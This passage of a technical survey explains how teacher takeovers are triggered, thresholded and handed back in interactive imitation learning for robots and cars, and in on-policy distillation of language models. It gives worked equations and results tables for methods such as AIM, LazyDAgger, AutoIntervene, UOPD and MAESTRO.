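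Easy-IIL reduced the share of human actions in the training data to between a ninth and a tenth of the level for HG-DAgger and two similar methods, and its average success rates were within four percentage points of theirs. Participants also rated the work as much less demanding. For example, the average workload rating for hanging up a cup fell from 62.5 to 28.8 on a scale of 100. The method reduces the work of controlling the robot, but a person still has to watch every attempt.

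The student can also become better than the assistant. These are the success rates on the two simulated tasks:

| | Basketball into hoop | Chicken into saucepan |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| Student, 30 demonstrations | 90.0% | 86.1% |
| Student, 50 demonstrations | 95.6% | 90.6% |
| Student, 80 demonstrations | 97.8% | 94.4% |

The person's corrections probably help here, because they show the student what to do where the assistant fails. The general-purpose robot model π0.5 would have been a poor replacement for the assistant. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the same single demonstration, it succeeded in only 22% and 14% of attempts.

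An assistant, unlike a person, can give its action at every step, so an engineer could also use an action-difference rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, and it is unclear how much better their random rule could get.

### Learning when to help and how

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, go further and train an agent to run the whole process. The agent repeatedly chooses one of three controllers for a real robot arm:

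- The student, which learns by reinforcement learning.
- Trajectory correction, which steers the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration.
- CodePolicy, a program that combines simple movements, such as reaching and gripping, using the estimated positions of the objects.

The chosen controller runs until it finishes or reaches a limit, and then the agent chooses again. The agent learns a Q-value for each choice from the task reward, minus a charge for using either form of help and a charge for time. If a controller runs for k steps and earns R after these charges, the target for its Q-value is

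R + γᵏ · (Q-value of the best choice afterwards).

The Q-value already assumes that the best available controller will act after the next step. Handing control back needs no separate rule, because the agent chooses the student when that choice has the highest Q-value.

A weak student might never get that chance. If CodePolicy works well from the start, the agent could keep choosing it and never detect that the student has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve regular periods in which the student must act without automated help. The periods get longer after the student makes good progress several times in a row, and shorter after it strays too far from the demonstration or a safety stop interrupts it.

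On five real tasks, the trained students succeeded in 89.7% of attempts on average, while the best older methods reached 83.7%. One of these older methods was HIL-SERL, in which a person makes all the corrections. The person controlled the robot for 54% of the training steps with HIL-SERL, but for only 0.8% with UniIntervene++, mostly to prevent accidents early in training. The student had just as much help overall with UniIntervene++, but almost all of it came from the two automatic controllers, which together with the person controlled the robot for 56% of the steps.

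In the ring-transfer task, the student's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from 0 to 88%. Lin and colleagues also tested what each part contributed:

| Training set-up | Ring transfer | Towel folding |
|---|---|---|
| Student without any help | 0% | 0% |
| Without CodePolicy | 0% | 0% |
| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| Both forms of help, chosen at random | 75% | 80% |
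| Both forms of help, chosen by the agent | 88% | 85% |

Having a helper that can do the task mattered far more than learning when to use it. Learned timing added 13 percentage points in one task and 5 in the other, and with 60 test attempts, 5 points is only three attempts. The versions with and without learned timing both kept the unaided periods, so comparing them doesn't show how much those periods contributed.

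UniIntervene++ also needs a task reward, a successful demonstration and a program that can handle the objects. An engineer who has all three has already solved a good part of the problem.

### When a model of the teacher is worth having

A model helps most when the teacher's time is scarce. In MetaDrive, AIM used 1,900 of the teacher's actions over 7,700 steps, whereas an action-difference rule would have needed one at every step. That difference would spare a human teacher a lot of work, but it hardly matters for a neural network, which can calculate an action in a fraction of a second. Predicting the network's action instead of calculating it only adds errors. AIM's practical value therefore depends on human teachers, but Cai and colleagues didn't test it with any.

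Learning from a real person's takeovers also introduces the delays that Zhu and colleagues studied. AIM's propagation might help, since it passes warnings back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, a warning keeps about 60% of its strength when passed back 50 steps. But propagation could also give high scores to harmless actions that came between the mistake and the takeover.

It is also unclear how many takeovers are enough to model a person. Zhang and colleagues argue that MILE needs too many to be practical, and that it requires the person's action probabilities in advance. Korkmaz and Bıyık say a handful is enough to train a policy with MILE.

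The most serious risk with AIM, as with SafeDAgger's classifier, is that it judges a dangerous action safe. The teacher then never sees the state, so nothing corrects the mistake. Easy-IIL avoids this by having a person watch. In UniIntervene++, the task reward reveals the failure even if nobody predicted it. AIM has neither safeguard after its first two drives.

Showing the teacher a few randomly chosen moments from the student's own driving would be a useful safeguard and take little of the teacher's time. AIM's student drove about 5,800 steps in MetaDrive, so checking 1% of them would take about 58 labels. If the teacher would have acted very differently in several of those moments, the engineer would know that the model was missing necessary takeovers. A sample that small could still miss a rare but fatal error, so it would make sense to check more often in places where a mistake can't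 be undone.

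## Setting the threshold and handing control back

An automatic rule compares a score with a threshold, and it can work badly even with a good score if the threshold is badly chosen. If the threshold is too high, the student keeps driving when the teacher should correct it, and if it is too low, the teacher drives most of the way. Hoque and colleagues saw both problems in 2021, when they tried nine settings of LazyDAgger on each of three simulated robots. High takeover thresholds could reduce the student's reward because the teacher took over too rarely, and the teacher's workload jumped at the lowest threshold.

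Unnecessary takeovers cost more than the teacher's time, because they also change what the student sees during training.

### How takeovers change the training data

Suppose the student always drifts onto the gravel after a certain bend. If the teacher takes over just before the bend every time, the training data contain no gravel, but the student will end up on it as soon as it drives alone. Theorem 3.2 of Xue and colleagues, from 2023, limits this mismatch:

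‖d_M − d_S‖₁ ≤ βγ/(1−γ) · E‖π_T − π_S‖₁

Here d_M is the share of time the car spends in each state when student and teacher share control, and d_S is the share when the student drives alone. Both weight step t by γᵗ. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. The right-hand side uses this sum to compare the teacher's and the student's action probabilities, averaged over the states in the shared drives.

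β is the weighted intervention rate from the same paper's bounds on return. The weighting is correct this time, because the shared driving differs from the student's own only on takeover steps.

The mismatch can therefore grow in proportion to β. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99, so the mismatch can grow fast. If the teacher and the student never choose the same action on takeover steps, the bound reaches 2 when the teacher controls about 1% of the steps. Above that share, the bound no longer limits the mismatch.

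A single takeover can make the mismatch as large as the bound allows. Suppose the road forks at the first step. The student would go left, the teacher takes over and goes right, and the two agree about everything afterwards. The shared drives and the student's own drives then have only the first state in common. The distance between them is 1.98, exactly the value of the bound, although the teacher drove for only one step. A fifty-step takeover on a straight road, where the teacher steers almost as the student would, changes far less, so the plain intervention rate is only a rough guide to the mismatch.

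Xue and colleagues also show that the student's return can fall below the best possible return by as much as the shared drives did, plus a term proportional to β. Good results during training are therefore weak evidence of the student's own ability when the teacher did much of the driving.

If the teacher never takes over, the mismatch is zero, but the student gets no corrections. The theorem covers only the mismatch, not the benefit of corrections.

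### Balancing two kinds of loss

AdapMen's bound on the student's shortfall, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, includes both sides:

pH + δε_bH²

Here δ is the intervention rate and ε_b is the student's error rate on the corrected steps. Raising the threshold p lets more small mistakes pass, which increases the first term, but it leaves the student fewer corrections to learn, which reduces the second. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold at which the two terms are equal:

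p = δε_bH

With H = 200, ε_b = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, p is 0.1. Each term is then 20, so the student's reward is at most 40 below the teacher's. The corresponding bound for cloning is ε_bH² = 400, which guarantees nothing because the total reward available on the drive is only 200.

A threshold that makes the two terms equal gives a total at most twice the lowest possible, though not always the lowest itself. Here both terms are 20, so the total is 40. If ε_b stays the same, a higher threshold makes the first term larger than 20, and a lower one leaves the second term at 20 or more, so no other threshold can bring the total below 20.

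Choosing the intervention rate δ also sets the threshold p. Since δ is the share of steps with a value gap above p, p is the (1 − δ) quantile of the value gap. With δ = 0.05, p is the 95th percentile. The paper calls p the δ quantile, but that would be the 5th percentile, and the teacher would control 95% of the steps.

AdapMen calculates each new p from the latest measurements of δ and ε_b, on the assumption that both change slowly. But δ also changes whenever p does, so the update can overshoot. Suppose the value gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.033, so that 5% of them exceed 0.1. The right threshold is then 0.1. If p starts slightly too high, at 0.12, the intervention rate is 2.7% and the formula gives a new p of 0.055. That raises the intervention rate to 19%, which gives a p of 0.39, and the next value is almost zero. If p moved only a quarter of the way towards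 its new value each time, it would settle near 0.1.

In the MetaDrive driving simulator, p and the intervention rate both fell as the student improved, but p changed sharply along the way. Liu and colleagues take these sharp changes as evidence that the threshold needs to adapt, though some of the changes may have been overshooting.

### Turning a target rate into a threshold

An engineer who knows how much help the teacher can give may prefer to start from a target rate. Suppose the last ten scores, in ascending order, were:

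0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.20, 0.35, 0.90

To trigger a takeover on 20% of steps, the engineer sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores, which is 0.20 here, so only 0.35 and 0.90 exceed it. The same method works for any score, whatever its units, including action differences and ensemble variance. Hoque and colleagues used it for both of ThriftyDAgger's signals.

Deciding whether to recalculate the threshold is harder. If the student improves and every score halves, a fixed threshold of 0.20 triggers on one step in ten instead of two in ten. If every score doubles, it triggers on five in ten. A recalculated threshold, such as AIM's percentile, would still trigger on two in ten either way. That keeps the teacher's workload predictable, but the student gets no extra help when its performance gets worse.

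A quantile only ranks the steps, so the rule would select two of the ten scores whether all ten came from harmless moments or all ten from dangerous ones. The teacher will also drive more than the target share, since a takeover usually lasts longer than the step that triggered it. If 5% of the student's steps trigger a takeover and each takeover lasts ten steps, the teacher drives about a third of the time.

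For LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues started with SafeDAgger's threshold, which classifies about 20% of the initial data as unsafe, and then raised it by hand. Each new threshold required another training run with the teacher. They acknowledge that this tuning adds to the burden the method is meant to reduce.

### When the teacher's behaviour changes

A threshold fitted to old demonstrations may also stop working when the teacher starts doing the task differently. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConformalDAgger to handle this case. It puts an interval around each action the student proposes and adjusts the width so that the interval contains the teacher's action, say, 90% of the time.

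For a single steering angle, the interval could run from a_S − q to a_S + q. Whenever the teacher acts, the method updates q:

q ← q + (λ/o) · (m − α)

Here m is 1 if the teacher's action fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), α is the target share of misses, λ is a step size, and o is the probability of seeing the teacher's action at that step. With α = 0.1 and λ/o = 0.1, a miss increases q by 0.09 and a hit decreases it by 0.01, so the width settles when there are nine hits for every miss. The full method adjusts the two ends of the interval separately.

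Dividing by o gives rare observations more weight, but it can also make the interval jump. In a test on share prices, where the method received the true price only 10% of the time, a large step size produced very wide intervals.

The student asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Zhao and colleagues set that limit by hand, choosing a value that led to few requests at the start. The method guarantees that the interval will contain the teacher's action at the target rate in the long run, but not that takeovers will come at the right moments. Robot tasks are also short, and the method resets its intervals at the start of each round.

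In the simulated test, a robot arm learned to carry a cup to a goal. The teacher took over at random on about 20% of steps, in addition to answering requests. In the fifth of 15 rounds, the teacher switched to a different goal. With ConformalDAgger, the teacher's share of the steps rose at once from about 20% to about 60%, while with EnsembleDAgger it stayed close to 30%. The ConformalDAgger student also learned the new goal faster. EnsembleDAgger probably failed to detect the change because the arm was still moving through familiar positions, where EnsembleDAgger's networks all predicted similar movements toward the old goal.

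LazyDAgger requested even more help than ConformalDAgger after the switch. This makes sense because LazyDAgger compares the two actions throughout a takeover, and a student still heading for the old goal can't meet the condition for regaining control. All the methods performed similarly both when the teacher's behaviour stayed the same and when only the robot's starting position changed.

Zhao and colleagues then had a real arm wipe a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The teacher trained it with straight strokes and later switched to a zigzag. After the switch, ConformalDAgger requested help clearly more often, while SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger requested it only slightly more often. After retraining, the student trained with ConformalDAgger made the most distinct zigzags. LazyDAgger sometimes requested help at similar moments to ConformalDAgger, but not in every attempt, so it collected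 less data on the new strokes.

ConformalDAgger depends on the unrequested takeovers because a confident student would otherwise never detect that the teacher had changed. If the teacher acts unprompted on 20% of steps, the first evidence of a change arrives after five steps on average. At 1%, the average is 100 steps, the maximum length of an attempt in the simulation. The teacher therefore has to spend time on these takeovers even when the student is doing well.

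### Chattering

When a score hovers around a single threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. Engineers call this chattering. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores on successive steps are:

0.42, 0.53, 0.48, 0.52, 0.47, 0.51, 0.44, 0.30, 0.18

The teacher takes over at 0.53, hands back at 0.48, takes over again at 0.52, and so on. Control changes six times in nine steps, and the teacher never has it for more than one step at a time.

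A lower threshold for handing back prevents this. If the teacher takes over above 0.5 and hands back only below 0.2, control changes twice, at 0.53 and at 0.18. Control engineers call the band between the two thresholds hysteresis, and most thermostats use it. But the teacher then drives seven steps instead of three. If each switch takes L units of time and each step takes one, the single threshold takes 6L + 3 units and the pair takes 2L + 7, which is less when L is more than 1.

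Hoque and colleagues gave LazyDAgger such a band. In simulation, they set the hand-back threshold to a tenth of the takeover threshold for two robots and to half of it for the third. The table compares LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger, which uses one threshold. The last column gives the switching time above which LazyDAgger costs the teacher less in total, measured in teacher actions:

| Simulated robot | Reduction in switches | Break-even switching time |
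|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 79% | 0 |
| Walker2D (walking) | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 46% | 7.6 |

A person who has to put down other work and walk over to the robot will easily take longer than these times. If the teacher is a program that takes control instantly, it gains nothing from fewer switches, and for the Ant it would do less work under SafeDAgger. But SafeDAgger collected so few corrections for the Ant that its student performed worse.

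Besides the band, LazyDAgger differed from SafeDAgger in simulation by adding noise to the teacher's actions. In the test with real fabric, its two thresholds were equal and it added no noise, but it still needed only 21 switches to SafeDAgger's 53. Most of that improvement must have come from using the actual action difference, not a predicted one, to decide when to end a takeover.

### A separate test for each direction

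AutoIntervene, the 2026 method by Tang and Zhi, switches to a different test when control changes hands. It stores successful attempts, each split into short stretches of camera images and movements. To judge a proposed movement, it finds the stored moments that look most like the current one and measures how far the proposal is from what the robot did then.

While the student is in control, the search covers only the part of the task that should come next, because a gripper above a towel can look similar before and after a fold. During a takeover, the operator may move the task forwards or backwards, so the search covers the whole memory. The two searches produce different ranges of scores, so each needs its own thresholds.

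Tang and Zhi set the thresholds as quantiles of the scores on six demonstrations kept out of training. While the student is in control, a proposal fails if its visual similarity is below the 5th percentile or its action distance is above the 95th. To regain control, the student needs a similarity of at least the 30th percentile and a distance no higher than the 70th. Control switches in either direction only after two such results in a row. They recalculate the thresholds after every round of training because the student's proposals have changed.

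They tested the method on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot, including folding towels and packing boxes. These are the averages after two rounds of takeovers:

| Training data | Success without help | Extra operating time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Plus 10 more demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Plus takeovers timed by a person | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Plus takeovers timed by AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 s |

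A person can keep control after the robot has recovered, and Tang and Zhi think these extra seconds dilute the useful part of the correction. They didn't test that explanation separately, and the person's timing worked slightly better on two of the seven tasks.

A further experiment looked at the switches themselves. The robot had to open the lid of a box that someone had moved by 5 centimetres, so its first grasp failed. There were ten of these attempts and ten normal ones, and each attempt ended after five takeovers at most. RND-DAgger, which uses a single novelty threshold, appears twice because Tang and Zhi tried it with a short and a long wait before handing back:

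| | Necessary takeovers made | Correct hand-backs after them | Normal attempts interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger | 4 of 10 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, short wait | 8 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, long wait | 8 of 10 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 10 |

Only 16% of RND-DAgger's takeovers in the disturbed attempts were necessary. Eight were necessary, so there must have been 50 in all, and every attempt reached the limit of five. A longer wait produced more correct hand-backs but didn't stop the chattering.

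LazyDAgger had the opposite problem. Its test for handing control back never succeeded because the student and the operator still disagreed after the recovery. A strict hand-back threshold prevents rapid switching between student and teacher, but it can also leave the teacher in control indefinitely.

The comparison covers one task and one kind of disturbance. Tang and Zhi set RND-DAgger's threshold to twice its average score on the training data, as its designers recommend. This seems to have been too low for their robot, because RND-DAgger interrupted nine of ten normal attempts. Some of AutoIntervene's advantage may therefore come from better calibration rather than from having separate tests. Both of AutoIntervene's signals still mattered, since it missed every necessary takeover without visual similarity, and only 56% of its hand-backs were correct without the action distance.

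### What counts as human effort

Supervising a student involves watching it, switching to and from other work, and operating the controls. Few studies count all of this. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, share a few people among many robots and assume that moving from one robot to another takes no time. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, have an operator watch one robot and take over by touching a handle. Their measures differ from each other and from the earlier ones:

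| Study | Watching | Switching | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger | Not counted | L units per switch | Teacher's actions |
| Fleet-DAgger | Not counted | Assumed to be instant | Steps spent controlling or resetting robots |
| AutoIntervene | Not counted | Not counted | Seconds in control |
| I3L | Not counted | Number of takeovers | Seconds in control and share of frames |
| AIM | Counted for human-gated methods | Not counted | Steps in control |

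The choice of what to count as human effort can reverse a comparison. Suppose that over 10,000 steps, a person who watches the student takes over 20 times and drives for 600 steps, while an automatic rule calls the person 40 times for a total of 900 steps. Human gating takes less effort if only driving counts. It still does if each of the two switches per takeover adds ten steps, which brings the totals to 1,000 and 1,700. But the watching person was busy for all 10,000 steps, so if watching counts as much as driving, human gating takes several times as much effort as the automatic rule.

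An automatic rule saves that time only if the person can do something else. AutoIntervene's operator corrects the robot through a pair of control arms that move with it, so a correction can begin at once. This setup is much less convenient for an operator in another room than for one already sitting at the arms.

### One person, several robots

When several robots share a supervisor, one that exceeds the threshold may have to wait because another needs help more. Suppose ten robots each need help 5% of the time, independently. One person has enough time on average, but two or more robots will need help at once about 9% of the time. If each needs help 10% of the time, that figure rises to 26%. Waiting is a bigger problem for a car on a motorway, which can't stop until help comes as a robot arm usually can.

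Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. To limit chattering, a supervisor who takes over has to stay for a minimum time, which was five steps in the simulations.

Hoque and colleagues recommend a version called C.U.R., which assigns supervisors first to robots that are stuck and need a physical reset, then to those that are uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are because they would soon get stuck again. The supervisors instead spend their time demonstrating the task on fewer robots.

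In 2022, Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors. The three settings were walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robotic hand. In all three, the robots completed more tasks under C.U.R. than under the other allocation rules. The hand also needed more resets under C.U.R., possibly because each reset gave a student that couldn't yet do the task another chance to drop the cube.

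Their main measure is the return on human effort:

(M/N) · total reward / (1 + human time)

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. C.U.R. scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. The measure has an odd weakness, though. Hoque and colleagues give a reward of 1 per completed task and count human time in hundreds of steps. With 10 people and 100 robots, a fleet that completes 500 tasks with 20,000 steps of help scores 0.25, while a fleet that completes three tasks with no help scores 0.3. It is only informative alongside the number of completed tasks, which the study also reports.

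C.U.R.'s lead was small in the experiment with four real robot arms pushing blocks and two people working remotely. People often chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the student's uncertainty about those choices looked like a need for help. The experiment also doesn't show how well a hundred real robots could be handled by a supervisor, who would have to work out what had gone wrong at each switch.

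### How the workload changes during training

Teaching should take less effort as the student improves, and I3L has some of the most detailed data on this. Ai and colleagues trained three kinds of robot on eight tasks, two of them simulated. An operator supervised 25 attempts per task in each of four rounds, and the student retrained on the corrections after every round. In the simulated tasks, the operator decided when to take over, but a program made the corrections.

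The handles on the real robots have their own hysteresis. The sensor's threshold for release is 60% of its threshold for touch, and control returns to the student only after a delay of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so a brief loss of contact doesn't end the takeover.

From the first round to the fourth, the average number of takeovers per attempt fell by 63%, the share of frames under human control by 70%, and the time under human control by 72%. The students' average success rate when tested alone rose from 26% to 94%, which suggests that takeovers did not fall only because the operators had become less attentive. Students that got 100 extra demonstrations instead reached 58%.

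Retraining between rounds also helped. In the two simulated tasks, four rounds of 25 supervised attempts led to success rates 4 and 10 percentage points higher than a single batch of 100 did, presumably because later corrections addressed mistakes the student was still making.

Three operators with different amounts of experience also each trained a robot to hang up a mug. They had control for 16%, 35% and 16% of the first round, and for 12%, 20% and 15% of all three rounds combined. If the rounds were equally long, they averaged about 10%, 13% and 14% over the last two. That would put the second operator, who began with about twice the others' share, close to them in the later rounds, but three people are too few to show whether this is typical.

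These figures all exclude the time the operator spends watching, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge. Attempts at the four real household tasks took about 83 seconds on average, so 100 attempts at a task required roughly 2.3 hours of watching. That time stays the same however rarely the operator takes over. As the student improves, watching makes up a growing share of the human effort, and counting only takeovers underestimates that effort more and more.

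## Takeover rules for language-model students

A language-model teacher can read everything the student writes and assign a probability to each word. Its supervision is limited by computing time rather than a person's patience.

### How on-policy distillation works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In on-policy distillation, a small student model attempts a task by itself. A stronger teacher model then reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each token in the same place. The training signal for a token is

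ln π_T(token) − ln π_S(token)

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_S is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the signal is −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. With the two numbers swapped, the signal is +1.6 and training makes the token more likely. Averaged over everything the student might write, the signal is never positive, and it is zero only when both models give the same probabilities. Training minimises the negative of this average, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

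Like DAgger, the method gives feedback on situations the student gets itself into. But the teacher's probabilities depend on all the text so far, including the student's mistakes. If the student drops a minus sign in the third line of a solution, the teacher may give high probabilities to the next lines because they follow from the third, and the student then scores well for working towards a wrong answer. An agent that uses tools also changes its surroundings. If it deletes a file it needs, every later step starts from a situation the teacher would rarely have reached, where the teacher's scores are less reliable.

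In *DASH-OPD*, Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student this way on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Its success rate went from 16.2% to 16.4%. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that distillation cut a smaller student's success rate from 36% to 22% on one type of household task in ALFWorld.

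The student also can't learn from the scores about a good action that it never tries. *UOPD* proves that a training step based on the scores can lower the student's chance of success even when the teacher is better than the student. Suppose the student picks each of three actions a third of the time, where A and B succeed and C fails. The teacher picks A 79.2% of the time, B 0.8% and C 20%. The strongest signal is against B, because the student picks it far more often than the teacher. Training moves probability from B to both A and C, and a step of size 0.1 raises the student's failure rate from 33.3% to 34.0%. A step of the same size that copies the teacher's actions lowers the failure rate to 32.9%.

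A takeover addresses both problems because it returns the attempt to a path the teacher knows and gives the student a better action to copy.

### One correction at a doubtful turn

*UOPD* (September 2026) includes a controlled test of how much a single takeover can do. An untrained student with 3 billion parameters first tried 100 ALFWorld tasks alone, with up to 50 turns each. A turn is one response, with some reasoning and one action, such as opening a drawer. A teacher with 7 billion parameters then scored every turn by the average log-probability it gave to the student's tokens. A quarter of the turns scored below −1.216, or a typical probability of about 30% per token.

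In each attempt, the experimenters found the first turn below this mark, leaving out the opening and closing turns. They replaced the student's response there with one from the teacher and let the student carry on. For comparison, they did the same at a random turn. These are the results on the 93 tasks for which they had matching replays:

| | Tasks solved | Attempts that returned to an earlier state |
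|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 13 (14%) | 94% |
| One correction at a random turn | 15 (16%) | 91% |
| One correction at a low-confidence turn | 24 (26%) | 81% |

The confidence here is the teacher's confidence in the student's action. The student may have been quite sure of itself.

The low-confidence corrections probably also came earlier than the random ones. If a quarter of all turns fall below the confidence threshold, the first should usually come within the first several turns, while a random turn in a 50-turn attempt comes halfway through on average. A later correction leaves the student less time to use the help, so some of the advantage may come from helping early.

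In the training method built on this result, the student proposes a response each turn, and the teacher takes over for that turn if the teacher's confidence in the proposal is unusually low. This resembles EGPO's probability test, but the threshold is a quantile of recent scores. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the target intervention rate falls steadily from 30% to 5%. The student learns from the teacher's scores on its own turns and copies the teacher's responses on the others.

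The theorem that writes the gain in return as a sum over takeovers has this form:

J(shared) − J(student) = E[ Σ (Q(h, a_T; student) − Q(h, a_S; student)) ]

Here h is the history so far, and the Q-values assume that the student continues alone after that. In the controlled test, the teacher took over exactly once per task, so the results directly measure the average value of a correction. A correction was worth 0.12 of a solved task (11/93) at a low-confidence turn and 0.02 at a random one.

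The theorem holds for any rule based on the student's proposal, so it can't show that low confidence identifies the useful turns. It also covers only the shared attempts, not what the student learns from them.

The trained students did better than with plain distillation at both sizes:

| | ALFWorld success, unseen tasks | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| 3B student, plain distillation | 85.3% | 77.5 |
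| 3B student, UOPD | 88.8% | 82.4 |
| 1.5B student, plain distillation | 84.8% | 66.3 |
| 1.5B student, UOPD | 86.6% | 76.8 |
| Teacher | 92.8% | 85.4 |

UOPD's accuracy was 2.7 to 8 percentage points higher on four sets of questions that require several web-style searches. The published error margins for ALFWorld and WebShop come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't include variation between training runs.

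The timing of takeovers also mattered in training. When takeovers happened at random turns but with the same target rate, the 3B student scored 83.8% and 77.3, no better than with plain distillation. Training the student on the teacher's response without carrying it out gave 84.3% and 77.6. More help lowered the WebShop score, which dropped to 69.9 when the target rate fell only from 50% to 30%.

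Low confidence from the teacher can also mean that there are many good options. If ten next words are equally good, the teacher gives each a probability of 10%, and the student gets a poor score whichever it picks. Subtracting the student's log-probability from the teacher's removes this effect, because the student would also give each word about 10%. UOPD used this version for the search questions. On ALFWorld, this version did almost as well as plain confidence, but on WebShop it scored only 77.3.

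### How much the teacher should write

In mathematics, the student writes one long solution and there are no turns, so a rule also has to decide how long each takeover lasts. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, measured what the teacher's text does to the training data before they designed their rule. They define the off-policy load of a solution as

(1/N) · Σ (ln π_T(token) − ln π_S(token))

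where N is the length of the whole solution and the sum covers only the tokens that the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher writes 100 of 1,000 tokens. If it gave each of them a probability of 0.6 and the student would have given each 0.2, the load is 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11. If the student would have given each 0.5, the load is only 0.018. The intervention rate is 10% in both cases, but the first solution is much further from anything the student would write.

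Longer takeovers led to more correct solutions and a higher load. Both grew roughly with the logarithm of the takeover's length, so extending a takeover from 100 to 200 tokens would have about the same effect as extending it from 200 to 400. The first few paragraphs account for most of the benefit and most of the load.

Wang and colleagues trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters and limited its responses to 515 tokens. Without takeovers, its accuracy peaked at 67.0%. The peak rose to 68.5% when the teacher's involvement was 15.6%, but fell to 64.5% when it was 31.5%. All the students got worse after their peak, but the one with the most help kept about 2.25 times as large a share of its peak accuracy as the one with none. Moderate help is therefore better if an engineer saves the best version of the student, but more help may be better if only the final version can be used. However,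 the gain of 1.5 points is small, and the best level of involvement could easily be different for solutions of normal length.

MAESTRO, a method from September 2026, computes disagreement between teacher and student at each token from two quantities. Coverage, C, is the share of the teacher's probability that falls on words the student also ranks highly. Similarity, B, compares how the two models divide their probability among the teacher's top words. The disagreement score is 1 − C·B.

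Suppose the teacher's three top words are "so", "but" and "wait", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The student's top three include "so" and "but" but not "wait", so C = 0.9. Among the teacher's three words, the student divides its probability as 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Then

B = √(0.6 × 0.8) + √(0.3 × 0.15) + √(0.1 × 0.05) = 0.98

and the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.12.

MAESTRO averages these scores over each paragraph, giving more weight to the first tokens because they tend to set the paragraph's direction. If the average exceeds 0.10, the teacher takes over at the end of the paragraph. The higher the score, the more paragraphs the teacher writes before the student resumes. The attempt stops after the second takeover. In an earlier test, students trained on solutions cut off after the second takeover reached the highest accuracy of the settings tried, in 2.1 hours instead of 2.8.

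These are the average accuracies on eight sets of competition problems. The teacher had 4 billion parameters, and Relay-OPD is an older method with takeovers of fixed length:

| | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| Plain distillation | 27.2% | 41.2% |
| Relay-OPD | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| MAESTRO | 31.4% | 47.1% |

With takeovers of fixed length, MAESTRO's 1.7B student reached 45.1%, about the same as Relay-OPD's student, so the variable length seems to account for MAESTRO's lead. Both parts of MAESTRO's score are also needed, since the student reached 43.3% with coverage alone and 44.5% with similarity alone.

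MAESTRO's training responses were 67% shorter than those of plain distillation, which saves a lot of computation. The teacher's share of the text fell from about 16% to 5% during training without a preset schedule, because the teacher and student increasingly agreed.

### Taking over with a probability

Any threshold treats scores just above and just below it very differently, although both are noisy estimates. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed STI-OPD, which replaces the threshold with a weighted coin toss. For each token in the student's proposed turn, let r be the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The k3 estimate of the divergence between them is

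k3 = r − 1 − ln r

which is never negative. The score s is the average of k3 over the turn, and the teacher takes over with probability s/(1 + s). This table shows three cases in which r is the same for every token:

| Teacher's probability as a share of the student's | s | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 16% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7% | 4 | 80% |

The teacher can still take over when a turn's score is low, and the student still has some chance of acting when it is high.

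k3 gives the correct reverse KL divergence when averaged over many samples from the student, but with a single sample it can make the rule more likely to interrupt a good choice than a bad one. Suppose a choice comes down to one token. The student picks the wrong token with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, and the teacher's probabilities are reversed. If the student picks the wrong token, r is 1/9 and k3 is 1.3, so the chance of a takeover is 57%. If it picks the right token, r is 9 and k3 is 5.8, so the chance is 85%. In a real turn, hundreds of other tokens dilute this effect. The simple log-ratio that UOPD's second score uses, known as k1, is higher for the wrong token than for the right one, as it should be, but it can be negative, and s/(1 + s) is then no longer a probability.

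The second part of STI-OPD concerns the teacher's tokens. The usual loss for a token is ln(π_S/π_T), and it assumes that the student wrote the token. In the example, its average over the student's choices is 1.76, the correct divergence. Over the teacher's choices it is −1.76, so minimising it would push the student away from the teacher. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each teacher token by the importance weight π_S/π_T. The average over the teacher's choices is then

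0.1 × 9 × ln 9 + 0.9 × (1/9) × ln(1/9) = 1.76

as it should be. But the right token gets a weight of only 1/9, so the student learns least from the corrections that it was least likely to think of. UOPD avoids this by copying the teacher's response at full weight.

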